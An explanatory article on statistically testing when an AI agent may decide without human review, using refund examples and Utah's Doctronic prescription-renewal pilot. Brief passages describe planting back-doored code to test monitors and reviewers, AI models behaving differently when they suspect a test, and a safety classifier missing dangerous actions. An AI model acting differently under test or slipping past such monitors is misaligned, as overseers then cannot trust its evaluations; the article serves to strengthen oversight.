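An organisation can review the cases where the agent and the human disagreed together with a random sample of those where they agreed. It removes both earlier answers so that the reviewers don't know which cases are which, then gives the mixed cases to a panel whose members decide separately. The panel's majority decision becomes the new reference. Because the panel reviews only a fraction of the agreements, the organisation must scale up the findings from that sample to represent all of them.

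The table continues the example of Agent B. The panel reviews all 50 disagreements, all 40 shared blocks and a random 91 of the 910 shared approvals.

| Group | Cases | Reviewed | Panel would block | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocked | 40 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Only agent blocked | 40 | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Only human blocked | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Both approved | 910 | 91 | 2 | 20 |

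By this estimate, 78 cases should have been blocked. Agent B caught 38 + 12 = 50 of them, or 64%. Without the sample of shared approvals, its catch rate would have looked like 50/58, or 86%. The same table shows that the original human caught 38 + 8 = 46, or 59%, so Agent B did slightly better than the person it might replace, though both missed more than a third of these cases.

The last row is imprecise, because finding two cases that deserved a block in a sample of 91 could easily happen whether the full group of 910 contained 5 such cases or 60. Sampling more heavily from cases that a simple rule flags as risky, such as large refunds, would find more of them for the same effort. The analyst would then have to scale up each part of the sample by its own factor.

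A perfect agent can score considerably higher when compared with a panel instead of one person. If three people each catch 80% of the cases that deserve a block, wrongly block 1% of the rest and err independently, their majority catches 90% and wrongly blocks 0.03%. A perfect agent would then have a kappa of 0.94 with the panel, compared with 0.79 with one person. Members must decide each case before discussing it, or one confident member may settle the answer for all three.

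When each person misses most of the bad cases, a majority vote catches even fewer than one person would. If their errors were independent, three people who each catch 13.6%, as the testers did, would produce a majority that catches only 5%. For streams like this, the organisation could send a case to an expert whenever any panel member wants to block it, or use cases whose answers it already knows.

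### Planted cases

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are good enough to serve as a standard by slipping cases with known answers into their ordinary work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for companies where AI agents do a growing share of AI research. The report comes from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It recommends planting flaws in agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and measuring the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. For major decisions reserved for people, it proposes a similar test of how often people overrule flawed proposals from agents.

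Two American precedents come from outside AI. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory does not, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues found that AI companies had tested their automated monitors this way, but they knew of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

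In a refund stream, the planted cases could be past requests that later proved fraudulent, with the names and amounts changed. Some should be legitimate requests that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who blocks everything would get a perfect score. The cases should also vary in difficulty, because a reviewer who stops an obvious forgery may miss a subtle one. A test with only obvious forgeries would give the organisation too much confidence in its logs.

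Pistillo and colleagues caution that tests with planted cases probably overstate how much reviewers detect in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. AI models do too, which matters if the organisation gives the agent the same cases. Planting cases rarely, and in the same format as real ones, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted cases, the organisation should treat 80% as the most it can expect them to catch in ordinary work.

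The results from planted cases belong in a separate table. Adding 50 planted frauds to 1,000 ordinary requests would double the base rate for blocking and change kappa, precision and every other measure that depends on it. The planted cases provide the human error rates for the ceiling calculation. They also let the organisation compare both the agent and its staff with the right answers, as Anthropic did with its testers. This is the only fair comparison left if the staff miss most of what they should stop.

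## How many decisions must be compared

Even when the human decisions are reliable, the sample needs enough cases that people blocked. If there are only a few, an agent can block all of them by luck, and thousands of approvals in the same sample won't show whether it was luck.

### What a perfect record can show

Suppose an organisation reviews 250 cases from a stream where people block 5%. It can expect about 12 blocks. An agent that misses 20% of blocks in the long run would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time, because an agent with a true miss rate of m has a (1 − m)^n chance of catching all n blocks.

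The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − m)^n equal to 0.05 gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 blocks the bound is 22%, so the agent could still be allowing that share of the cases people would block. The formula doesn't use the other 238 cases.

With more than about 30 blocks, the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to doctors who read reports of operations without complications. The ordinary margin-of-error formula doesn't help here because it gives a margin of zero when nothing has gone wrong.

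| Blocks, all caught | Upper bound on miss rate | Cases needed, human blocks 5% | Cases needed, human blocks 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 240 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 14% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 1,180 | 5,900 |
| 299 | 1% | 5,980 | 29,900 |

These case counts are averages, so a sample of 1,180 will often contain fewer than 59 blocks. It is safer to choose the number of blocks first and collect cases until the sample contains that many.

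Some harms are too rare for this approach. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between a worrying rate of harm and an acceptable one. When the acceptable rate is half the worrying rate, and the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, 520 clean trials multiply the odds of the worrying rate by only 0.77. If the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, 100,000 clean trials are not enough to halve the odds. An organisation worried about a command that might destroy a database once in a million actions won't get enough examples from shadow mode. It needs other evidence, such as planted cases or a technical limit on what the agent can delete.

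### Good agents also fail

A rule that allows no misses rejects many agents whose true miss rate is within the limit. If the limit is 5%, an agent with a true miss rate of 2% should pass, but it has only a 30% chance of catching 59 blocks in a row.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills that consists of 100 runs and allows no safety aborts. Twelve attempts reached a success score of at least 95, but five of them failed solely because of aborts. One of the five had a single abort in the exam and none in 300 new runs, so it was probably unlucky. The exam can also pass a skill that should fail, since a skill that aborts in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without an abort.

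The solution is to collect more blocks and allow a few misses. In every row below, an agent with a true miss rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Misses allowed | Blocks needed | Cases needed, human blocks 5% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 44% |
| 4 | 181 | 3,620 | 70% |
| 10 | 336 | 6,720 | 92% |

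*CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying automated control policies, notes that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate nears the permitted one. For example, an agent with a true miss rate of 4% would need roughly 2,700 blocks, or about 55,000 cases on this stream, for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 5%. Few organisations can compare that many decisions, so in practice an agent has to be much better than the limit to pass.

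### Ten thousand ordinary actions and 52 dangerous ones

Real evidence can be very lopsided. Anthropic's March 2026 test of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode used 10,000 ordinary actions and only 52 dangerous ones. Dangerous examples are scarce because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it.

The classifier's 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed actions, and its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the 0.4% false-block rate is about 0.3% to 0.5%. An organisation could therefore predict quite accurately how often the classifier would interrupt people needlessly, but not whether it would miss one dangerous action in eleven or one in three. Estimating the miss rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 220 real examples.

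Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them. The interval around that rate is narrow, about 4% to 7%, but it doesn't overlap with the interval for the 52 real actions. The artificial attempts were probably easier to catch, so combining the two sets would have narrowed the interval but made the estimate less accurate.

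### The margin of error around kappa

Kappa also varies from sample to sample. Cohen's approximate standard error, for n cases, is

√(p_o(1 − p_o)/n)/(1 − p_e)

For Agent B, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000)/0.122, or 0.056. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.70. With 250 cases and the same proportions, the interval is 0.37 to 0.81, which runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" in Landis and Koch's table.

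The formula treats chance agreement, p_e, as fixed, although it varies from sample to sample. In *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations*, Cesana and Antonelli (2026) therefore call the formula a preliminary approximation and prefer a longer one, published by Fleiss and colleagues in 1969, that uses every cell of the table. In 1979, Fleiss and colleagues described repeated failures to find a correct standard error for kappa.

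The longer formula gives Agent B a standard error of 0.052, so using the simple one makes little difference here. The difference is larger when blocks are rarer. For an agent with an 80% catch rate and a 4% false-block rate, on 1,000 cases of which people block 1%, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.11 and the longer one gives 0.08.

Neither formula is reliable when the sample has only a few blocks. In Gwet's simulation, with samples of 20 people, the longer formula implied a typical standard error of about 0.18, while kappa's actual standard deviation was 0.39. The two nearly matched with samples of 100. If the agent and the human agree on every case, the standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 1 however small the sample.

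Statistical software can add another error by miscalculating the standard error of Fleiss's kappa. Gwet (2020) found in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that SPSS and an R package used a formula that is valid only for testing whether agreement is zero. In his simulations, the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 56% to 60% of the time. A corrected formula raised that to between 93% and 95%.

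A bootstrap avoids these formulas. A computer draws 1,000 pairs at random from Agent B's 1,000 pairs of decisions, putting each one back before the next draw, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates kappa for the new set, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same procedure works for the catch rate, the cost of mistakes or the skill score against a simple rule. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* compared the methods for Fleiss's kappa and found that bootstrap intervals were valid where the usual intervals contained the true value far too rarely.

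But bootstrap resamples can contain only the kinds of case already in the sample. If the agent caught all 12 blocks, every resample will also show a perfect catch rate, and the bootstrap interval will have zero width even though the true miss rate could be 22%. *Evaluation of Jackknife and Bootstrap for Defining Confidence Intervals* found a milder form of this problem with another agreement measure, where bootstrap intervals became too narrow as agreement approached its maximum. The exact bound on the miss rate works better for a perfect or nearly perfect record.

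### Planning a sample around kappa

An organisation that wants a precise kappa has to choose the number of cases before it has the table of agent and human decisions. *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible*, a post from Gwet's company AgreeStat, argues that kappa's sensitivity to the base rate hinders that choice. However many cases two raters decide, some pattern of decisions gives kappa a standard error above 0.31.

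A table with one shared block, one disputed case and 998 shared approvals comes close to that worst pattern. Kappa is 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.31. Raising the approvals to a million would change neither figure much, because both depend mainly on the other two cases.

A sample size can still be calculated if blocks keep arriving at a steady rate, because the standard error then shrinks as the sample grows. An organisation with a few months of logs can estimate that rate, but the required sample size depends heavily on the estimate. The table uses the longer formula to show how many cases it takes to measure kappa to within 0.1 for an agent with an 80% catch rate and a 4% false-block rate.

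| Human blocks | Kappa | Cases needed | Human blocks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 0.77 | 250 | 50 |
| 5% of cases | 0.60 | 1,050 | 52 |
| 1% of cases | 0.27 | 2,230 | 22 |

Someone who planned for a 20% base rate when the actual rate was 1% would collect about a ninth of the cases needed. The last row also has only 22 blocks, which gives the catch rate a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. A sample large enough to estimate kappa can therefore still be too small to estimate the miss rate precisely. A gate's sample size should be based on the number of blocks needed to measure the miss rate.

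Cesana and Antonelli warn that a sample size calculated to give an interval of a certain width achieves that width only about half the time, because the data may turn out more variable than expected. They recommend increasing the planned size until the chance of achieving that width is at least 80%.

### Reviewing more of the likely blocks

Human review usually takes the most effort in the comparison, since the agent can decide every case in shadow mode with little extra work. The organisation can reduce that effort by sampling risky cases more heavily and then weighting the results to represent all cases, as in the panel review of shared approvals.

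Suppose a fraud filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 refund requests. The organisation has time to review 1,000 requests, so it randomly picks 400 flagged and 600 unflagged ones. Each reviewed flagged request then represents 2.5 flagged requests, and each reviewed unflagged request represents 15 unflagged ones.

| | Reviewed | Both block | Only agent blocks | Only human blocks | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
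| Flagged | 400 | 148 | 64 | 28 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 580 |
| Sample, unweighted | 1,000 | 150 | 80 | 30 | 740 |
| Weighted to the stream | 10,000 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 9,100 |

The sample contains 180 human blocks, but 1,000 requests picked at random would contain about 50. The weighted row has the same proportions as Agent B's table, while the unweighted row would misrepresent the same agent.

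| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Human block rate | 18% | 5% |
| Raw agreement | 89% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 83% | 80% |
| False-block rate | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Kappa is higher in the unweighted sample because blocks are much more common there, even though the false-block rate looks more than twice as bad. The kappa of an enriched sample therefore doesn't apply to the real stream of decisions. The distortion can be large. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, balancing two examiners' answers on 60 eyes raised kappa from 0.18 to 0.77 with the same seven disagreements. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* found that the sampling method also changed PABAK.

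Weighting is easy to forget for some measures. *Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder* compared a language model and a set of fixed criteria with doctors' reading of emergency department records. The researchers sampled records based on the fixed criteria's results, so precision for those criteria needed no weights. Every measure for the language model needed them, because the sampling was not based on the model's answers.

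The extra blocks improve precision less than their number suggests. In the refund example, the margin of error on the catch rate falls from about 11 percentage points to about 8, the same as for a random sample of roughly 1,750. Only 4 of the 180 blocks come from unflagged requests, but each counts 15 times, so those four account for about two thirds of the remaining variance. A filter that missed more of the blocks could eliminate the gain in precision.

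The method works better with a filter that ranks cases well. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a check on a language model that picks out paragraphs about wages from notes of conversations with firms. Drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands of the model's score, instead of sampling at random, cut the standard deviation of the estimated catch rate from 0.034 to 0.014. A random sample would need to be about six times as large to match that. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides cases into groups, to protect against badly wrong scores, and also samples the riskiest cases in each group more heavily.

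### Cases that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that trials may be correlated when they share a setup or an operator. The same may be true of refund requests from one customer or permission prompts from one programming session.

Suppose 59 blocked requests came from 12 customers, each of whom made about five. If the agent treats all of one customer's requests alike, it has passed 12 tests and not 59, and the upper bound on its miss rate is 22%, not 5%. When requests from one customer are only partly alike, survey statisticians divide the number of cases by a design effect,

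1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of cases per customer and ρ is the correlation between the agent's results on two cases from the same customer. With five cases each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 59 blocks are then worth about 20, and the bound is 14%.

The simplest solution is to use one case per customer. If that leaves too few cases, a bootstrap can resample whole customers instead of single requests, which preserves the similarity among each customer's requests. No calculation can correct for a sample that lacks one kind of case entirely, such as a fraud that appears only at Christmas.

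### Testing every week until the agent passes

An organisation that wants to deploy an agent will probably retest it after a failure. Suppose it tests the agent every week on 59 new blocks and deploys it the first time the agent catches them all. An agent with a true miss rate of 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing in any one week, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten weeks and a 92% chance in a year.

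Adding each week's cases to the earlier ones and recalculating reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The epidemiologist Klim McPherson warned doctors about this in 1974, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*. If researchers check the accumulating results of a clinical trial ten times, each time with a 5% risk of a false positive, the total risk is nearly 20%. Using a threshold of 1.07% at each check brings the total back to 5%, but only if they fix the number and timing of the checks beforehand.

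A sequential test lets the organisation check after every case and stop whenever it likes. One version keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Suppose the limit on the miss rate is 5% and the organisation hopes the agent's true rate is about 1%. After each case that a person blocked, it multiplies the score by how much more likely the result was at 1% than at 5%:

- if the agent caught the case, by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042
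- if the agent missed it, by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2

The agent passes when its score reaches 20. If its true miss rate is 5% or more, the score doesn't tend to grow, and Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that this holds for any stopping rule, whereas ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees if someone uses the data to decide when to stop.

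Being able to stop at any time requires somewhat more blocks: an agent that makes no mistakes passes after 73 instead of 59. Each miss cuts the score to a fifth of its value, and recovering from it takes about 39 more catches. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% would eventually pass, but would need roughly 120 blocks on average.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) compared the two approaches in 10,000 simulated sequences of coin flips. Five ordinary tests wrongly concluded that a fair coin was biased 16.5% of the time, while a sequential test did so 3.1% of the time. Sequential tests can also require fewer trials, up to 32% fewer for one that *Physical AI* cites for comparing robot policies. *CELEUS* (2026) combines this kind of test with the selection of informative cases, so an organisation can use enriched sampling and still stop early.

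The guarantee applies to one unchanged agent and one continuous score. Resetting the score to 1 after a bad month would bring back the problem of weekly tests. The procedure that Mairittha and colleagues describe for their shadow-mode gate would do the same, because developers re-engineer a system that misses its target and test it again until it passes, with no limit on attempts. A re-engineered agent should get a new test, on cases its developers haven't used to fix it. But if ten versions all have a true miss rate of 5%, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Raising the pass mark from 20 to 200 would keep that chance below 5% for up to ten versions. A version that made no mistakes would then need 129 blocks to pass.

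## Setting, opening and monitoring a gate

Utah has been running an autonomy gate in public since January 2026. Doctronic, a company whose AI system answers health questions, wants the system to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The system asks a patient about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, then either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It may renew only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, and may not change a dose or handle controlled substances.

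### The rules of the Utah pilot

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which Doctronic and two state agencies signed in October 2025. Part 3C of Schedule B sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
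| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

Press accounts differ from the signed agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the 250 reviewed decisions applied to each class of drug, which was not in the agreement. A similar rule now applies. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines moves to phase two separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

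Moving one group at a time is an improvement, because a good record on allergy tablets is poor evidence about blood thinners. But the rule counts filled prescriptions, and a group could reach 250 with hardly any requests that a doctor would have refused.

The reporting rule is better. Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed with each kind of decision. Anyone can rebuild the two-by-two table from those figures. A system that approved everything would be easy to spot because it would have no denials.

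However, the agreement lists "physician concordance rate" among the benchmarks for phase one without setting a pass mark. Utah's later pilots do set pass marks. Legion Health's system, which renews psychiatric medicines, must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first mark allows four disagreements. If doctors would refuse only four of the 250 requests, a program that always approved would pass. If they would refuse ten, a system could approve four of those and still pass, with a miss rate of 40%.

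For pilots in which an AI system starts a treatment, such as an acne cream, the state requires at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require referring the patient to a person. The second requirement is much more useful because it covers the cases where a wrong approval does the most harm. Meeting it is stronger evidence when more hard stops came up during the test.

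### The evidence in the proposal

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%.

Neither number is about renewals, and treating a new sore throat is a different problem from renewing a blood pressure tablet that someone has taken for six years. The diagnoses differed in 95 cases but the plans differed in only 4, so in at least 91 cases the AI and the clinician named different illnesses and still recommended matching plans. That may be good medicine if most of these patients needed rest and fluids whatever they had. But then a program that gave everyone the most common plan might also score well, and without that program's score we can't tell how much judgement the 99.2% agreement reflects.

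### Rebuilding the table

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It had escalated the other 28% to doctors, who judged the escalation right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the disputed 9% of recommended renewals, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result.

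Counting a request for more information as a block, 100 typical requests divide like this:

| | Doctor would not renew yet | Doctor would renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalates | 19.3 | 8.7 | 28 |
| AI recommends renewal | 6.5 | 65.5 | 72 |
| Total | 25.8 | 74.2 | 100 |

Raw agreement is about 85%, kappa is 0.61 and AC1 is 0.75. Always renewing would have agreed with the doctors 74% of the time. The AI's skill relative to that rule is 0.41, so its decisions clearly depend on something in the cases.

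The miss rate is less reassuring. The AI had recommended renewing about a quarter (6.5 out of 25.8) of the requests that doctors would not have renewed as they stood. The headline figure of 91% does not show this because it is a share of the AI's recommendations, not of these requests.

The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, which alone could put the miss rate anywhere from 23% to 27% and kappa from 0.60 to 0.63. The table also applies the 69% to every escalation, although Fierce Healthcare's wording suggests that it may cover only those made for clinical reasons. Sampling error is probably larger than either of these effects, since Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. With 250 cases, about 64 would be requests that doctors would not renew, and the margin of error on the miss rate would be about 11 percentage points either way.

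A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor thought so raises agreement with the AI's recommendations from 91% to 97%. On that basis, the AI missed 2.2 cases out of 21.5, about a tenth, and kappa is 0.71.

The second reviews covered only disputed renewals, so even coin tosses would have raised the 91% to 95.5%. But the first doctors may have been too strict in some of those cases. A blind review that included some undisputed renewals would have shown which miss rate is right. Until someone does one, a tenth is best read as the optimistic figure.

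The difference affects whether to use the AI. Suppose one missed case does as much harm as c needless escalations. By the first doctors' judgement, the AI's mistakes then do as much harm as 6.5c + 8.7 needless escalations per 100 requests, while sending every request to a doctor causes 74.2. The AI is the better choice only if c is below about 10, or below about 32 if the second reviews count. c could easily be below 10 for an allergy tablet renewed without a recent blood test, but it is probably above 32 for a drug that can cause internal bleeding.

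### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a new assessment of side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without this assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

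The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that reviewers rated each disagreement for risk. They said phase two would begin only after phase one had been consistently safe. This is a fair answer about phase one, but it doesn't address the board's objection to what comes afterwards, which is the purpose of the pilot.

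The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, also reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is the right kind of comparison, and it makes Legion's 98% requirement seem odd for a stream like Doctronic's, because human doctors would probably fail it.

But agreement between doctors is a useful benchmark only if they decide independently, and in this pilot they were reviewing the AI's recommendations. The American College of Physicians (2026) raised this problem of "automation bias" in a letter to the board and argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use on its own. It wanted independent evaluators to check whether the system misses clinically significant problems.

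Blinding alone would not fix another problem, which is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor didn't know about it either, and the two would agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that long-term records matter most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot treats, and that a pharmacy dispensing record lacks the laboratory results and doctors' notes in a full medical record. The office encourages patients to share their full records but doesn't require it, partly because many Utah adults have no regular doctor and many ordinary refills are based on equally limited information. That may be a reasonable policy, but for measurement, at least some of the reference decisions should come from doctors who can see the full record and question the patient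 themselves.

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to automated refills soon. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state would decide on any extension.

### A procedure for opening a gate

An organisation can avoid most of these arguments by settling the terms before it collects any data. The following order works for most decision streams.

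1. **Define the class of cases.** Use facts that are known before anyone decides, so that the agent's own judgement doesn't determine which cases it gets. Utah did this with a list of about 190 medicines. It later removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the May memorandum proposed bleeding questions before any renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, with a single "yes" sending the patient to a doctor.
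2. **Fix the costs and the error limits.** Decide how many needless blocks are as bad as one missed block, and turn that ratio into a maximum miss rate and a maximum false-block rate.
3. **Collect blind reference decisions.** People decide a random sample of the class without seeing the agent's answers, and a panel checks some agreements as well as the disagreements. Keep going until the sample contains the planned number of human blocks.
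4. **Score the simple rules on the same cases.** If a limit on the amount does as well as the agent, use the limit.
5. **Compare the upper confidence bound with the limit.** The agent passes if the bound on its miss rate is below the maximum, and likewise for its false-block rate. A point estimate below the maximum isn't enough.
6. **Check that kappa is clearly above 0.** An agent that meets strict limits on both error rates will do this automatically. The check takes a minute, and it exposes limits so loose that a trivial policy could meet them.
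7. **Open the gate only for the classes that pass.** People go on deciding the rest.

We can apply this procedure to Agent B using the numbers already worked out for refunds. If a missed block is 20 times as bad as a needless one, one acceptable pair of limits is a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 8.9%. Agent B missed 10 of the 50 cases that people blocked, which is exactly 20%, but the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 32%, so it fails. If its true miss rate is 20%, more data would not help it pass, because the upper bound would approach 20% without falling below it.

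Suppose instead that the company had written down two classes of request before the test, returned goods and parcels reported missing. It had also chosen a simple rule, blocking every request above £200, to compare with the agent. A panel has confirmed the human decisions.

| | Returned goods | Missing parcels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Human blocks | 30 | 20 | 50 |
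| Missed by Agent B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Needless blocks by Agent B | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 9.5% | 70% | 32% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Cost of Agent B's mistakes | 25 | 215 | 240 |
| Cost of the £200 rule's mistakes | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Agent B passes the test for returned goods. Testing two classes gives it two chances to pass, so the company should halve the 5% risk of error for each class. This raises the bound from 9.5% to 11.6%, which is still well within the limit. The false-block rate is 4.4%, with an upper bound of about 6%.

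The agent fails badly on missing parcels, and the £200 rule does better. The rule would not pass either, because it blocks 60 of the 380 legitimate claims. People should keep deciding missing-parcel claims. Kappa is clearly above 0 in this class even though the agent misses half of the claims it should stop, so the sixth step can be used to reject an agent but not to approve one.

### What disappears when the gate opens

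During shadow mode, a human decides every case. After the gate opens, people see only the refunds the agent blocks. They can still count its needless blocks, but they can't count its misses, because those are all among the refunds it approves, which nobody checks.

Suppose 10,000 requests for returned goods arrive in a month and 500 of them deserve a block. If Agent B's true miss rate is 5%, it blocks 475 of the 500, along with about 420 legitimate requests. Staff review these roughly 895 cases and uphold 475 blocks. They only know about the bad requests the agent blocked, so the log shows a catch rate of 100%. If the miss rate rose to 20%, staff would uphold 400 blocks and the log would still show 100%.

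Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when the answer being tested determines which cases get checked. A larger log doesn't reduce it. Complaints don't reveal the missed errors either, because a customer who receives a refund they weren't owed will not complain. Complaints work only a little better for prescription renewals. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of any serious safety incident. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a patient who slowly becomes dizzy on a dose that no longer suits them may never connect the dizziness with the renewal.

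The remedy is to have a person decide a random sample of the agent's approvals afresh. Auditing 10% of the approvals on this stream means reviewing about 910 a month.

| True miss rate | Bad requests approved in the month | Expected number in the audit | Chance of finding six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 38% |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 93% |

An audit of this size will usually show when the miss rate has reached the 20% limit, but it will not measure the rate precisely. If the auditors find ten bad approvals, the month's total could plausibly be between 50 and 180. The table also assumes that auditors recognise every bad request they review. If they recognise only 80%, the expected numbers fall by a fifth.

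The same 10% audit is much weaker for a company with 1,000 such requests a month. At a miss rate of 20%, the agent would approve ten bad requests a month, and the audit would include one on average and none in about a third of months. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor way to plan an audit. The company should work out how many misses it needs to find to notice a breach of its limit, then review enough approvals to find that many, sampling the risky ones more heavily.

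Utah's third phase has this weakness. If one group of medicines produces 200 renewals a month, a 5% review covers ten of them. Even if doctors would object to 3% of the renewals, the review would find no objections in about three months out of four. Phase two is much stronger because, although the AI's renewals take effect without prior approval, a doctor later reviews every one, so no misses are left out of the count. Other organisations could copy phase two wherever they can undo a wrong approval within a few days.

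Auditors also need to judge each case without knowing what the agent decided. If the agent approved every case in the audit, auditors will soon learn to approve every case too. The organisation can add some cases the agent blocked and hide the agent's decisions on all the cases.

### Drift

The stream of requests may change after the gate opens. Suppose fraud among returned goods doubles, so that 10% of requests should be blocked, while Agent B's miss rate stays at 5% and its false-block rate at 4.4%. Agent B would then approve 50 bad requests a month instead of 25, but its kappa would rise from 0.66 to 0.79, so anyone monitoring only kappa would see an improvement.

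The old limits also need to change when the base rate rises from 5% to 10%. With a cost ratio of 20 and the same standard as before, an agent with a 4.4% false-block rate could miss up to 24% of warranted blocks at the 5% base rate, but only about 11.5% at 10%. Each percentage point of missed blocks now lets through twice as many bad requests, so a limit of 20% would be too loose.

The company can watch for this kind of drift without human review by tracking the agent's block rate, which would rise from about 9% to 13%. Drift is more dangerous when the extra fraud takes a form that the agent doesn't recognise. The agent then approves all of the extra fraud, and its block rate falls slightly because there are fewer legitimate requests to block by mistake. The company would discover this only through the audit.

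People's standards also change. Under a new refund policy, approvals that used to be correct can become mistakes, and the old reference decisions then measure agreement with a policy that no longer applies. The company should replace those decisions and retest the agent under the new policy.

The system's users may also change. Utah's office acknowledges that the pilot's users were self-selected in unknown ways. If early users were mostly confident, healthy people with simple prescriptions, the error rates from phase one may not hold for later patients.

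### New versions of the agent

Changing an agent's model, instructions or confidence threshold makes it a new agent, and the old test results don't carry over, even when the change is a response to the test. For example, Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its escalations too cautious.

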